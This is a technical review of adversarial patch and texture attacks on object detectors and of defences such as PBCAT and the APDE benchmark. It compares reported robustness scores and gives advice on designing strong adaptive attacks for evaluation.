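Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether L-infinity training protects classifiers from attacks that someone could print. They digitally added adversarial spectacle frames to photographs of faces and adversarial stickers to images of stop signs. Under strong versions of these attacks, the best L-infinity-trained models correctly classified fewer than 40% of the faces and fewer than 50% of the stop signs. But the models had learned to resist the kind of attack they trained on. One face model, trained against changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, still classified 69% of faces correctly under a 20-step L-infinity attack of that size. The models therefore probably failed because the test attacks differed from the training attack.

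They then trained classifiers on images with an adversarial rectangle somewhere in them. Running PGD at every position would have taken too long, so they moved a plain grey rectangle across the image, found where it raised the loss most, and ran PGD only there. A faster version used the gradient to shortlist 10 or 30 positions. Under the sticker attack, classifiers trained with the full search recognised over 90% of stop signs, and those trained with the shortlist recognised about 85%. The test used only 40 signs, but it is encouraging that training on one rectangle helped against several stickers of other shapes.

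In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020), the attack optimizes the patch's position as well as its pixels. After each pixel update, it tests shifting the patch a few pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the shift that raises the loss most. This takes four extra passes through the network at every step, or one if the attack tests a single random direction. On CIFAR10, training against this attack did not reduce clean accuracy, with an error rate of 8.8% compared with 9.7% after ordinary training. Measured robustness depended on the attack used. A network trained on patches at random positions had an error rate of 16.4% under a 10-step patch attack and 57.2% under a 1,000-step one.

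A universal pattern takes a lot of computation to find because it has to work across the dataset, and the best pattern changes whenever the model's weights do. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) addresses this by keeping a library of patches throughout training. At each step, the method picks a patch, improves it with a few gradient steps and trains the model on the result. It then moves the stored patch part of the way towards the improved version, so the library adapts as the model changes.

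The large library matters because a model can overfit to a narrow set of attacks. Metzen and colleagues compared their method, which uses 1,000 patches, with an earlier one that updates a single patch. They tested both on small ImageNet pictures, with patches covering 14% of each. The earlier method scored 41% when the test attack started from random noise, but 9% when it started from a piece of a real photograph. The 1,000-patch method scored at least 53% under all four attacks they tried.

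They also trained a YOLOv3 traffic-light detector, with one patch per image. A universal patch covering 0.45% of the image lowered the ordinary detector's mAP from 41% to 9%. After training, mAP under attack was 35% or 38%, depending on how they initialised the library, and clean mAP remained 41%. Much of the harm to the ordinary detector came from false detections, as its mean recall fell only from 47% to 37%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about appearing attacks than about hiding attacks.

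### Why many objects make patch training expensive

Training a detector may require a patch for every object in an image, while training a classifier requires only one patch per image. Li and colleagues estimated how many network passes each method would need per training step. In their formulas, $n$ is the number of objects, $k$ the number of attack steps, $t$ the number of positions to try and $p$ the number of candidate patches. The last column gives an example for an image with seven objects, the COCO average.

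| Method | Passes per training step | Example with seven objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rao and colleagues | $n\times k\times(1+t)$ | 350 (10 steps, 4 shifts) |
| Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik | $n\times(t+k)$ | 420 (30 positions, 30 steps) |
| Metzen and colleagues | $n\times(p+1)$ | 42 (5 candidates) |
| Li and colleagues (PBCAT) | 1 | 1 |

The most crowded COCO training image, with 63 objects, would need nine times as many passes with each of the older methods. These estimates are probably too high, because the factor $n$ assumes the attack deals with one object at a time. PBCAT updates all the patches in an image at once, and a developer could probably adapt the older methods to do the same, though with a less careful search for positions. Li and colleagues did not train detectors with the older methods, so their comparison rests on these formulas rather than measured times or scores. They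 also describe all three as methods for classifiers, which overlooks the traffic-light detector.

### How PBCAT makes a training image

PBCAT starts from the same robust backbone as AdvOD and trains on COCO. A person's bounding box might, for example, be 100 pixels wide and 250 tall.

1. Each box has a 50% chance of getting a patch, so the detector also sees many objects without one.
2. The method chooses the patch's centre at random, from a Gaussian distribution around the centre of the box. The patch is a square whose side is $\sqrt{2}/5$, or about 28%, of the box's diagonal:

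$$s=\frac{\sqrt{2}}{5}\sqrt{100^2+250^2}\approx 0.283\times 269\approx 76\text{ pixels}$$

3. The square covers 5,800 pixels, or 23% of the box. The method divides it into 8 by 8 sub-patches, each between 9 and 10 pixels wide.
4. One backward pass gives the gradient of the loss for every pixel. The method averages the size of the gradient within each sub-patch and keeps the 32 sub-patches with the highest averages. The parts it keeps cover just under 12% of the box.
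5. Each pixel in those parts moves by 8/255 in the direction that raises the loss, up to a total change of 64/255.
6. A faint global perturbation also changes every pixel in the image, by at most 4/255.

Step 2 places patches randomly to keep the detector from using them to locate the boxes. Some clues remain, because the patch's side is still a fixed fraction of the box's diagonal and patches appear only on or near objects. Dropping half the sub-patches may obscure the first clue, and leaving half the boxes without patches makes the second less useful.

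Step 4 replaces the search for a good position. Gradients are largest where changing the pixels affects the loss most, and the same backward pass computes them for every object in the image.

The limit in step 5 makes the training patches look more like stains on the object than posters pasted over it. A mid-grey pixel with a value of 128 can only darken to 64 or lighten to 192, while a printed patch could make it black or white. For FCOS and DN-DETR, Li and colleagues halved the limit to 32/255.

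PBCAT also saves computation by reusing gradients, a technique called FreeAT. Each backward pass gives the gradients for both the pixels and the weights, and PBCAT updates both. It repeats each batch eight times so that the attack can develop, and makes one eighth as many passes over the dataset. AdvOD uses the same technique with four repeats, and Li, Chen and Hu found that full PGD training took 20 times as long for similar robustness. Training Faster R-CNN on eight NVIDIA 3090 graphics cards took 44 hours with PBCAT and 34 hours with AdvOD.

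### PBCAT's results on Faster R-CNN

Li and colleagues mainly tested how well detectors find people, using three attacks optimised against each defended detector. AdvPatch is the patch attack by Thys and colleagues, AdvTexture covers clothes in a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT makes the pattern resemble camouflage. They ran AdvPatch on the Inria photographs of pedestrians. For the two textures, they rendered a 3D person in the adversarial outfit against 130 background photographs. The table gives AP50 in per cent.

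| Training | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean renderings | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT clearly performs best under all three attacks. Its texture results are the most surprising because its training images contain no textures. Zhang and Wang's method looks useless against AdvTexture but fairly good against AdvCaT, which is why a test needs more than one texture.

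The clean-image results on Inria understate how much accuracy adversarial training can sacrifice. AdvOD lost only 0.3 points on the Inria photographs but 13 points on COCO, which has 80 classes and much busier scenes. PBCAT's loss of 0.8 points on Inria is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects objects in general.

Li and colleagues also attacked the detectors on COCO, using small patches optimised separately for each image. PBCAT's lead over AdvOD was much smaller here. It scored 34.5% for people, compared with 30.1% for AdvOD and 17.5% for ordinary training. Averaged over all classes, the figures were 37.8%, 30.7% and 18.4%.

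To find out which parts of PBCAT mattered, they trained versions without some of them:

| Training images contain | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and the global perturbation | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| A random half of the sub-patches and the global perturbation | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
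| The half with the largest gradients and the global perturbation | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone gave no protection against AdvPatch. Li and colleagues argue that training on small patches doesn't prepare a detector for textures, which cover a much larger area. That may explain the results in the last two columns, but not why patch training failed against AdvPatch, which is itself a patch.

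Training on square patches and the global perturbation together worked well against AdvPatch, but did worse than AdvOD against both textures. AdvOD trains on a global perturbation without patches, so the square patches may have made the detector less robust to textures. The comparison is rough because AdvOD was trained separately with its own settings. Choosing sub-patches by their gradients raised the texture scores well above AdvOD's, while choosing them at random helped only against AdvCaT.

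The results are also sensitive to the settings. Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of 50% cut AP50 under AdvTexture from 60.2% to 19.0%, and keeping 30% cut it to 43.7%. Treating every pixel as its own sub-patch gave 20.4% under AdvTexture but 59.4% under AdvCaT, the best score for that attack. Li and colleagues compared settings using the same three attacks as in their main results, so the chosen settings may suit those attacks better than others. They report the full method's AP50 under AdvTexture as 60.2% in the main results and 63.3% in two of the ablations, a difference too small to change these conclusions.

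### Results on other detectors

PBCAT had the highest score in every test on FCOS and DN-DETR too, but the margins varied widely. "Per-image patch" is the small-patch attack on COCO.

| Detector | Training | Per-image patch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | AdvOD | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
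| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | AdvOD | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Against the AdvPatch attack, PBCAT improved FCOS by only 4 points over ordinary training, while AdvOD made it 24 points worse. On DN-DETR, AdvOD helped against patches but gave almost no protection against textures. PBCAT did far better against AdvTexture than against AdvCaT on FCOS, but on DN-DETR it did better against AdvCaT.

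With AdvOD training, the three detectors scored within 3 points of one another under an L-infinity attack on COCO, but under AdvPatch they scored 56.1%, 29.9% and 23.5%. The finding that the head hardly matters may therefore be specific to L-infinity attacks, and a developer who trains a new type of detector should not assume that it will be as robust to patches as an old one.

PBCAT's results are least favourable in the per-image patch column, where it beat AdvOD by about one point on both detectors, even though AdvOD had never trained on patches. AdvOD's clean AP50 on COCO was 46.6% with FCOS and 49.1% with DN-DETR, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

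Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family for practical reasons. They say that adversarially training a detector requires a robust backbone, but YOLO models use custom backbones and nobody had released adversarially trained versions. Training one on ImageNet was beyond the scope of their work. This doesn't show that YOLO can't be adversarially trained, since Zhang and Wang had improved the robustness of YOLOv3 without such a backbone, as had Metzen and colleagues. The omission still leaves a gap, because YOLO models are popular and much of the work on printed patches targets them.

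### Repeated rounds of patch training on YOLOv10

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, trained YOLOv10 on patches in five rounds. They optimised a patch against the ordinary detector, trained the detector on images containing it, then optimised a new patch against the improved detector for the next round. The patches stayed fixed throughout each 100-epoch round, unlike in PBCAT. Metzen and colleagues had warned that a model can easily overfit to patches that rarely change.

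During training, each person had a 25% chance of getting a patch, placed at random inside the person's bounding box. Bayer and colleagues kept this share low because a detector trained on too many patches may learn to treat them as part of a person and detect people who aren't there. In testing, they put patches on about half of the people and also pasted copies at random places in the images, which can reveal this error as false detections.

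They tested every detector against patches from every round. For each round, they optimised four new patches that no detector had trained on, using full knowledge of the previous round's detector. As a control, they also tested with plain grey patches. Their metric is COCO's main AP, which is stricter than AP50. The ordinary detector scored 59% for people on clean images and 52% with grey patches.

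When training used one new patch per round, adversarial patches lowered AP by 10 points on average and 16 points at worst, compared with grey patches. All the adversarially trained detectors resisted the first round's patches better than the ordinary detector. Patches from later rounds were more damaging on average. This training lowered clean AP by at most about one point, far less than L-infinity training usually does.

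The detectors could also lose robustness they had gained. When Bayer and colleagues used three new patches per round and discarded the old ones, each new detector did worse than its predecessor against the kind of patch the predecessor had trained on. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set prevented this, but new patches optimised against the trained detectors still did more harm than grey ones. Each patch took about three and a half hours to optimise, which limited the number of rounds, so it remains unclear whether more rounds would eventually make the detector robust to new patches.

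## Which attacks should a defence have to face?

A detector can do well against one printed attack and badly against another. For example, the DN-DETR that Li and colleagues trained with PBCAT had an AP50 of about 56% under AdvPatch and AdvCaT but only 17% under AdvTexture. An evaluator therefore needs several attacks that exploit different weaknesses. Each attack must also be strong enough to substantially reduce the performance of an undefended detector.

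### What the standard attacks do

AdvPatch is the usual starting point. Thys and colleagues optimised this square patch to lower the highest objectness score in the image. It tests whether a detector can still find a person with a small but strong pattern on their torso. The patch's position matters a lot. Thys and colleagues always centred it during optimisation, and they noticed that it was off-centre when YOLOv2 still found the person.

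Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, measured what happens when the camera sees only part of a patch, as it does when the wearer turns. They repeated AdvPatch like wallpaper and pasted random squares of the result onto people. YOLOv2's average precision was 83%, compared with 35% for the intact patch. (As in Thys and colleagues' test, the figure for clean images is 100% by construction.)

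The AdvTexture attack is designed to work whichever part of the clothing the camera sees. It trains a network to generate patterns from which any random crop lowers the detector's confidence, then searches for the most damaging tile that repeats without a seam. Random crops of this texture lowered average precision to 36%. With printed clothes, the average success rate was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, so anyone who uses AdvTexture as a test should state how much of the body it covers.

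*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) limits the texture to camouflage, which people already wear. Its attack, AdvCaT, uses a few fixed colours, each with its own set of control points, and a pixel usually takes the colour of the nearest point. The optimiser shifts the blotches of colour by moving these points, to hide a 3D model of a person in a matching T-shirt and trousers from the detector. In a survey of 93 people, one AdvCaT T-shirt scored 4.9 out of 7 for naturalness, against 5.1 and 6.1 for two ordinary ones.

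AdvCaT and AdvTexture fool Faster R-CNN in different ways. When Hu and colleagues counted a person as detected only if a box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one, both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. At a threshold of 0.1, AdvCaT still succeeded 99% of the time, but AdvTexture only 22%. Under AdvTexture, the detector usually still drew a box around the person, but the box fit poorly and was often much too large. AP50 counts both failures as misses, so a better AP50 under AdvTexture could mean that training made the boxes more accurate, rather than that the detector now detects people it used to miss.

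T-SEA is a patch attack designed to transfer to detectors the attacker can't access. Zheng and colleagues describe how it varies the training images, disturbs the model and cuts out parts of the patch during optimisation, so that the patch doesn't depend on the quirks of one model. Li and colleagues made T-SEA patches on an ordinary Faster R-CNN and tested them on the PBCAT-trained one, which scored 90.9%. The same detector scored 77.6% against AdvPatch, which they optimised directly against it. T-SEA is therefore a reasonable test of an attacker with limited access, but a poor substitute for a direct attack.

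GNAP and DM-NAP produce patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog. GNAP searches the possible outputs of a generative adversarial network for an image that lowers the detector's confidence, and DM-NAP does the same with a diffusion model. These attacks test defences that recognise patches by their unnatural look. They could also fool an adversarially trained detector that has only learned to ignore noisy patterns. But the patches tend to be weaker because the attacker has fewer images to choose from.

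Stop signs are flat, rigid and nearly identical, which makes them easier to model than people, but they grow quickly in the image as a car approaches. Two common attacks, RP2 and SysAdv, therefore optimise a patch over many sign sizes. According to Wu and colleagues, RP2 draws the sizes uniformly from a range, while SysAdv draws them from a distribution based on real recordings. SysAdv therefore better tests whether a detector can find the sign at the distances that matter to a driver.

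Appearing attacks do the opposite of all these by raising the detector's confidence where there is no object. They can show whether adversarial training has taught the detector to treat a patch as part of a person, the error that Bayer and colleagues tried to avoid.

### The APDE benchmark

Zheng and colleagues built APDE to compare defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs from Inria and COCO, making 94,000 images. For hiding attacks, they put a patch on every labelled person. For the appearing attack, they put a patch 30 to 80 pixels wide at a random place in a photograph with no people.

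APDE compares 11 defences. Nine try to find the patch and remove it, and the other two come with proofs of robustness. The comparison doesn't include AdvOD or PBCAT, but its results still help in deciding which attacks to run on an adversarially trained detector.

The 94 patches are less varied than they might seem, because they come from only 13 attacks, some of which are closely related. Eight of the attacks were each run on all 11 detectors and account for 88 patches, while the other five account for six. Three of the eight are versions of T-SEA that differ only in how they update the patch, and two are versions of AdvTexture, one of which omits the generator network. That version was much weaker in Hu and colleagues' test on YOLOv2, where it lowered average precision to 66%, compared with 36% for the version with the generator.

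APDE also uses AdvTexture only as a patch, which makes the attack far milder, and Zheng and colleagues leave printed clothing to future work. Undefended detectors in APDE had an AP50 of 44.4% under AdvTexture patches, while Li and colleagues' undefended Faster R-CNN scored 0.2% when the texture covered a whole outfit. The detectors and images differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a gap.

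### Weak attacks raise the average

Undefended detectors averaged about 93% AP50 for people on APDE's clean images. The table gives their scores under five of the hiding attacks, along with those of three defences.

| Attack | No defence | SAC | PAD | NutNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 52.4 | 68.4 | 72.3 |
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 73.6 | 68.0 |
| AdvTexture (as a patch) | 44.4 | 58.8 | 72.8 | 80.2 |
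| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 81.3 |
| GNAP | 73.5 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 80.5 |

SAC scores highest against the two natural-looking attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, but it contributes almost nothing to those scores, because detectors with no defence do just as well. Including these two attacks raises SAC's average by nearly eight points, from 53.3% over the three stronger attacks to 61.0% over all five. PAD and NutNet, the two better defences, tie at 76.5% over all five attacks, which hides NutNet's two-point lead on the three stronger ones.

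In *DISPATCH*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) tested their defence against AdvPatch, natural-looking patches and AdvTexture patches. The defence uses a diffusion model to regenerate the whole image, then replaces only the parts of the original that changed most. With DETR, the last two attacks again left little for a defence to recover. An undefended DETR scored 94.5% on clean images, 87.7% under natural-looking patches and 87.1% under AdvTexture patches, a drop of about seven points in each case.

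They concluded that DETR is more robust than the convolutional detectors they tested. But their DETR scored 65.6% under AdvPatch, whereas Li and colleagues' undefended DN-DETR scored 2.4%. In APDE, another relative of DETR had the lowest undefended score of all 11 detectors, at 4.6%. These are different models, but the gap is so large that I would suspect a weak attack before crediting the architecture for DETR's higher score.

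A weak attack can still be worth running if it targets an assumption behind the defence. Wu and colleagues made a smooth version of the SysAdv patch, which succeeded against an undefended detector 37.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the original. They tested both against LGS, a defence that looks for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. LGS cut the original's success rate to 52.1% but raised the smooth version's to 41.4%. Reporting each result next to its undefended score shows this failure, which an average of the two results would hide.

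### Mean and worst case

An attacker can choose whichever pattern works best, so the lowest score usually matters more than the average. Zheng and colleagues report both for hiding attacks. These are some of their AP50 figures:

| Defence | Mean, all detectors | Lowest, all detectors | Mean, Faster R-CNN | Lowest, Faster R-CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 84.0 | 75.1 |
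| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 80.1 | 67.7 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 85.8 | 75.5 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 80.6 | 55.9 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |

NutNet and PAD have nearly equal average scores, but their worst-case scores differ by almost 15 points. The lowest score across all detectors can also be misleading, because it may reflect just one detector. PAD's lowest score, 41.0%, comes from CenterNet, while its lowest on Faster R-CNN was 67.7%. A developer who has already chosen a detector should look at the results for that detector. On Faster R-CNN, LGS has a slightly higher mean than PAD, but its worst case is 12 points lower.

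Zheng and colleagues also list an average of 30.7% for undefended detectors, but this can't be the mean over the same eight main attacks. The five undefended scores in the earlier table add up to 259.6, so the mean over eight would be at least 32.4% even if the other three attacks had reduced AP50 to zero. The 30.7% may be a worst case instead, in which case subtracting it from a defence's mean would overstate the improvement.

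Even a worst-case score covers only the attacks included in it. In a separate test, SAC scored 4.2% under AdvCloak, a rectangular patch that its designers optimised with random bending to imitate cloth. SAC's lowest score in the main results is 20.6%, so those results must leave out AdvCloak.

### Patch shape

The AdvCloak result comes from a comparison of patch shapes, in which Zheng and colleagues tested nine defences. The AP50 figures for four of them are:

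| Defence | Square (T-SEA) | Rectangle (AdvCloak) | Circle (AdvSticker) | Dog (UPC) | Cartoon (LAPs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NutNet | 81.9 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 |
| PAD | 79.9 | 59.0 | 78.6 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| NAPGuard | 78.5 | 52.2 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| SAC | 48.9 | 4.2 | 40.4 | 52.4 | 54.2 |

All nine defences did worst against the rectangular patch. NAPGuard lost 26 points against it, but only one to four against the irregular patches. Zheng and colleagues conclude that NutNet and PAD are consistently robust across shapes, while NAPGuard does worse against irregular patches because it marks patches with rectangular boxes. That explanation fits only part of the data, because the rectangle should then have suited NAPGuard best.

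Each shape in this test comes from a different attack, so we can't tell whether the rectangle did more damage because of its shape or because AdvCloak is a stronger attack. A better test would run one attack with several masks of equal area and give the undefended score for each. It would be useful for PBCAT, which cuts all its training patterns from squares.

### Results for appearing attacks

APDE's results for appearing attacks all come from one patch, made on YOLOv2 to be detected as a person. Here a higher AP50 means the attack works better, because the evaluator treats the patch as the object to find. Without a defence, AP50 was 35.4% on YOLOv2 and 23.4% on YOLOv3, but only 1.8% on Mask R-CNN, where there was almost nothing to defend against. PAD and NutNet reduced it to zero on all six detectors tested. SAC halved it on YOLOv2 but made no real difference on YOLOv3. Since some defences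 did well against both hiding and appearing attacks, Zheng and colleagues concluded that the attacker's goal isn't the main influence on how well a defence works.

Ma and colleagues got a different result for PAD when they tested it on APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches designed to make detectors report false objects. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported a false object of any class at the patch. PAD only lowered the success rate from 42.4% to 33.8%, while NutNet lowered it to 25.0%. They noticed that PAD found the patches and painted them black, but some detectors then reported the black shape as an object.

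The two results are compatible because APDE counts only false people. When Ma and colleagues counted only false objects of the class the attacker wanted, PAD also did well, reducing the attack's success rate to 1.7%. But that version of the attack succeeded only 8.2% of the time without a defence. Counting false objects of every class is a harder test, and more relevant to a car that might brake for any of them.

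### What makes an attack strong?

Two evaluators can run an attack with the same name and get very different results, because much of its strength comes from the settings. For example, Li and colleagues' attack on COCO uses PGD to optimise a separate square patch for every object in every image, with 200 steps and a step size of 2.

An evaluation has to consider the number of attack steps and the step size together. With a step size of 2 levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale, 200 steps can change a colour value by up to 400 levels, enough to turn black into white. With only 20 steps, a mid-grey value of 128 could only move between 88 and 168, a limit that isn't in the threat model. Larger steps would remove that limit but might overshoot the most damaging patterns. RobustDet, for example, seemed robust until Li, Chen and Hu attacked it with smaller steps.

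A simple check is to add attack steps until the score stops falling. Rao and colleagues' classifier, for example, looked far more robust after 10 steps than after 1,000. Li and colleagues report results only for 200 steps, so a longer attack might lower PBCAT's score further.

Restarting an attack means running it again from a different starting pattern and keeping the most damaging result. Restarts matter less for small L-infinity attacks, where Mądry and colleagues found that different starts led to similar losses. They can matter a great deal for patches, as Metzen and colleagues found when they started an attack from a piece of a photograph instead of noise. Li and colleagues don't mention restarts for their COCO attack.

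The attack's loss determines which kind of error the attacker looks for. Thys and colleagues' patch hid far more people when it lowered the objectness score than when it lowered the "person" score, but that was on YOLOv2, and many detectors have no objectness score. AdvCaT instead lowers the "person" score of whichever box best overlaps the real person. This loss works for many kinds of detector and is close to what the evaluator will count.

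Patch size needs a precise definition. Li and colleagues say that their COCO patches cover 1% to 5% of each bounding box, but their formula makes each side of the patch about a seventh of the box's diagonal. The patch therefore covers 4% of a square box and more of any other shape, such as 5.8% for a person 100 pixels wide and 250 tall. Differences in size can also make attacks hard to compare. Ma and colleagues made their AdvTexture patches a quarter taller and wider than their AdvPatch ones to imitate clothing, which gave the AdvTexture patches 56% more area.

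The COCO attack fits a new patch to each object, whether or not the patch could be printed, while AdvPatch requires one printable pattern that works on every person. The choice of attack can change the conclusion. PBCAT's lead over AdvOD was much smaller under the COCO attack than under AdvPatch, though the images and patch sizes also differed.

When an attack will be printed, the random changes applied during optimisation matter as much as the number of steps. Hu and colleagues made two sets of AdvCaT clothes. The set optimised with simulated stretching and folding of the cloth fooled Faster R-CNN 86% of the time, and the set optimised without it only 19%. Requiring the clothes to look natural also weakened the attack. AdvCaT succeeded more often when the optimiser had more freedom over individual pixels, but it looked less like camouflage.

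### A few types or many similar patches?

Adding attacks with similar patches mostly repeats the same test, so a long list of attacks is not necessarily thorough. Zheng and colleagues compared the patches from five attacks using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ in the features a neural network extracts from them. For patches made on Faster R-CNN, the distances between AdvPatch, T-SEA and AdvTexture ranged from 57 to 75. GNAP and DM-NAP were 149 to 173 away from those three, and 138 from each other. Adding two more versions of T-SEA to such a list mainly counts T-SEA three times in the average.

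Computation is the other reason to keep the list short. An attack on an adversarially trained detector has to start again for each new version of the model. Bayer and colleagues needed about three and a half hours per patch. At that rate, running 13 attacks with five restarts each would take more than nine days, while four attacks would take just under three. An evaluator with a fixed budget who runs all 13 will probably have to cut the steps or restarts, which makes each attack weaker.

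For a person detector, a small suite could contain:

- a patch on the torso, optimised directly against the trained detector
- AdvTexture and AdvCaT as whole outfits, since one mostly spoils the boxes and the other hides the person
- an appearing attack, with false objects of every class counted
- a patch away from the person, such as the one described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), which can go anywhere in the image and make the detector miss every object

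A natural-looking or smooth patch is worth adding if there is reason to think the detector has only learned to recognise noisy patterns. For traffic signs, SysAdv could replace the clothing attacks.

The best argument for a longer list of attacks is that nobody knows in advance which one will be the worst. Few people would have guessed that, of APDE's 13 attacks, AdvCloak would be the one to reduce SAC to 4.2%. NAPGuard also did surprisingly badly against AdvTexture patches on YOLOv2, with an AP50 of 47.5% compared with 72.9% under T-SEA. That result was partly predictable from the distances, because the AdvTexture patches made on YOLOv2 looked very different from the T-SEA ones.

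Ready-made patches like APDE's take little computation to run, so an evaluator can use the whole collection to look for unexpected failures and keep most of the computation for the small suite. A detector that fails against the ready-made patches has a real weakness, but passing is much weaker evidence of robustness because Zheng and colleagues optimised those patches against undefended detectors.

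## When is an attack adaptive enough?

An attack can prove that a detector fails, but not that it is robust. If the best patch an evaluator finds lowers AP50 to 60%, a better patch might lower it to 20%. A score under attack is therefore only an upper bound on the detector's robustness:

$$R_{\text{proved}}\;\le\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}R(a)\;\le\;R(a_{\text{tried}})$$

$R(a)$ is the detector's score under attack $a$, and $\mathcal{A}$ contains every attack that the threat model allows. The evaluator wants the minimum of $R(a)$ over $\mathcal{A}$ but can rarely compute it. The score measured under any allowed attack is an upper bound on that minimum, and a stronger attack brings the bound closer to it. For a few defences, a proof also gives a lower bound.

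Evaluators usually tighten the upper bound with an adaptive attack, which they design and optimise against the defended system itself. But an evaluator can know everything about a defence and still attack it badly, as researchers working on image classifiers have repeatedly found.

### Lessons from image classifiers

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all of which supposedly withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking in which the defence spoils the gradients an attacker would follow. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, under the original papers' threat models. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

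Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described three causes and a way round each:

- Some steps, such as JPEG compression or thresholding, have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real step but computes the gradient as if it were something smooth. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
- A random defence gives a different gradient each time. The attacker averages over many random draws, using the same expectation over transformation that makes patches work from several angles.
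- A long chain of computations can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole chain.

In the simplest version of BPDA, the attacker pretends that the awkward step does nothing:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Here $g$ is the defence's filter, $f$ is the model, and $L$ is the attacker's loss. The attacker filters the image $x$ to get $z$, works out which change to $z$ would help the attack, and makes that change to $x$ instead.

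This shortcut works only if the filter's output resembles its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several filters on clean images and found that blurring and JPEG compression largely preserve an image's structure, so BPDA works fairly well against them. Diffusion models add noise to an image and then generate a cleaned-up version. This changes the structure even when there is no attack, so BPDA works much less well against them. A failed BPDA attack on a diffusion defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence works.

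In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into general guidance. They asked researchers to try seriously to break their own defences, run each attack until it stops improving, plot accuracy against the attacker's budget, and include attacks that don't use gradients.

Adaptive attacks then became standard, but many were still too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry (2020) broke 13 published defences whose developers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. Some of the original attacks had left out part of the defence, and others had used a loss that could improve without bringing the attack closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues recommend the simplest attack that directly targets the whole defence, and they warn that no single method works for every defence. They chose the 13 to illustrate these lessons, so we can't infer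 from them what share of all published defences would fail.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

Some results would be impossible if the attack were perfect. When one of them appears, either the gradients are misleading the attacker or the attack has some other fault. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list these signs:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. The iterative attacker could take the same step and then improve on it, so the iterative attack should do at least as well.
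- A transfer attack does more damage than a white-box attack. The white-box attacker could simply have used the transferred pattern.
- Random guessing finds damaging patterns where the gradient attack finds none. Following useful gradients should work better than guessing.
- Raising the budget doesn't help the attacker. Every pattern that obeys a tight limit also obeys a looser one.
- An attack with no limit still fails. Such an attacker could paint over the whole object, so the score should fall to about zero.

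All five take little effort to check on a detector. For example, the evaluator can enlarge the patch until it covers the person, or compare the optimised patch with random noise of the same size. If the noise does as much damage, the optimisation has achieved nothing. Plotting the loss at every step also helps. A flat line from the start suggests that the gradient is close to zero, while a line that jumps about suggests randomness or steps that are too large.

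An attack can pass these checks and still be weak, so the safest response is to keep changing the attack. Li, Chen and Hu needed only a smaller step size to defeat RobustDet.

### Attacking an adversarially trained detector

Adversarial training is one of the easier defences to attack properly because it changes only the detector's weights. It adds no filter or random step, so an attacker can compute gradients as they would for an ordinary detector. Li and colleagues therefore attacked PBCAT directly, without BPDA.

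A direct attack is enough if the evaluator optimises it afresh on the adversarially trained weights, uses a loss that matches the attack's goal, and runs enough steps. The easiest mistake is to reuse patches from the undefended model. For example, Wu and colleagues tested adversarial training on stop signs with patches optimised on the undefended detector, so the low success rates measure resistance to transferred patches. Patches optimised on the adversarially trained detector would probably succeed more often.

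The loss for a hiding attack should lower the confidence of the boxes that could count as finding the person, because an attack can raise the detector's total loss by creating false detections elsewhere without hiding the person.
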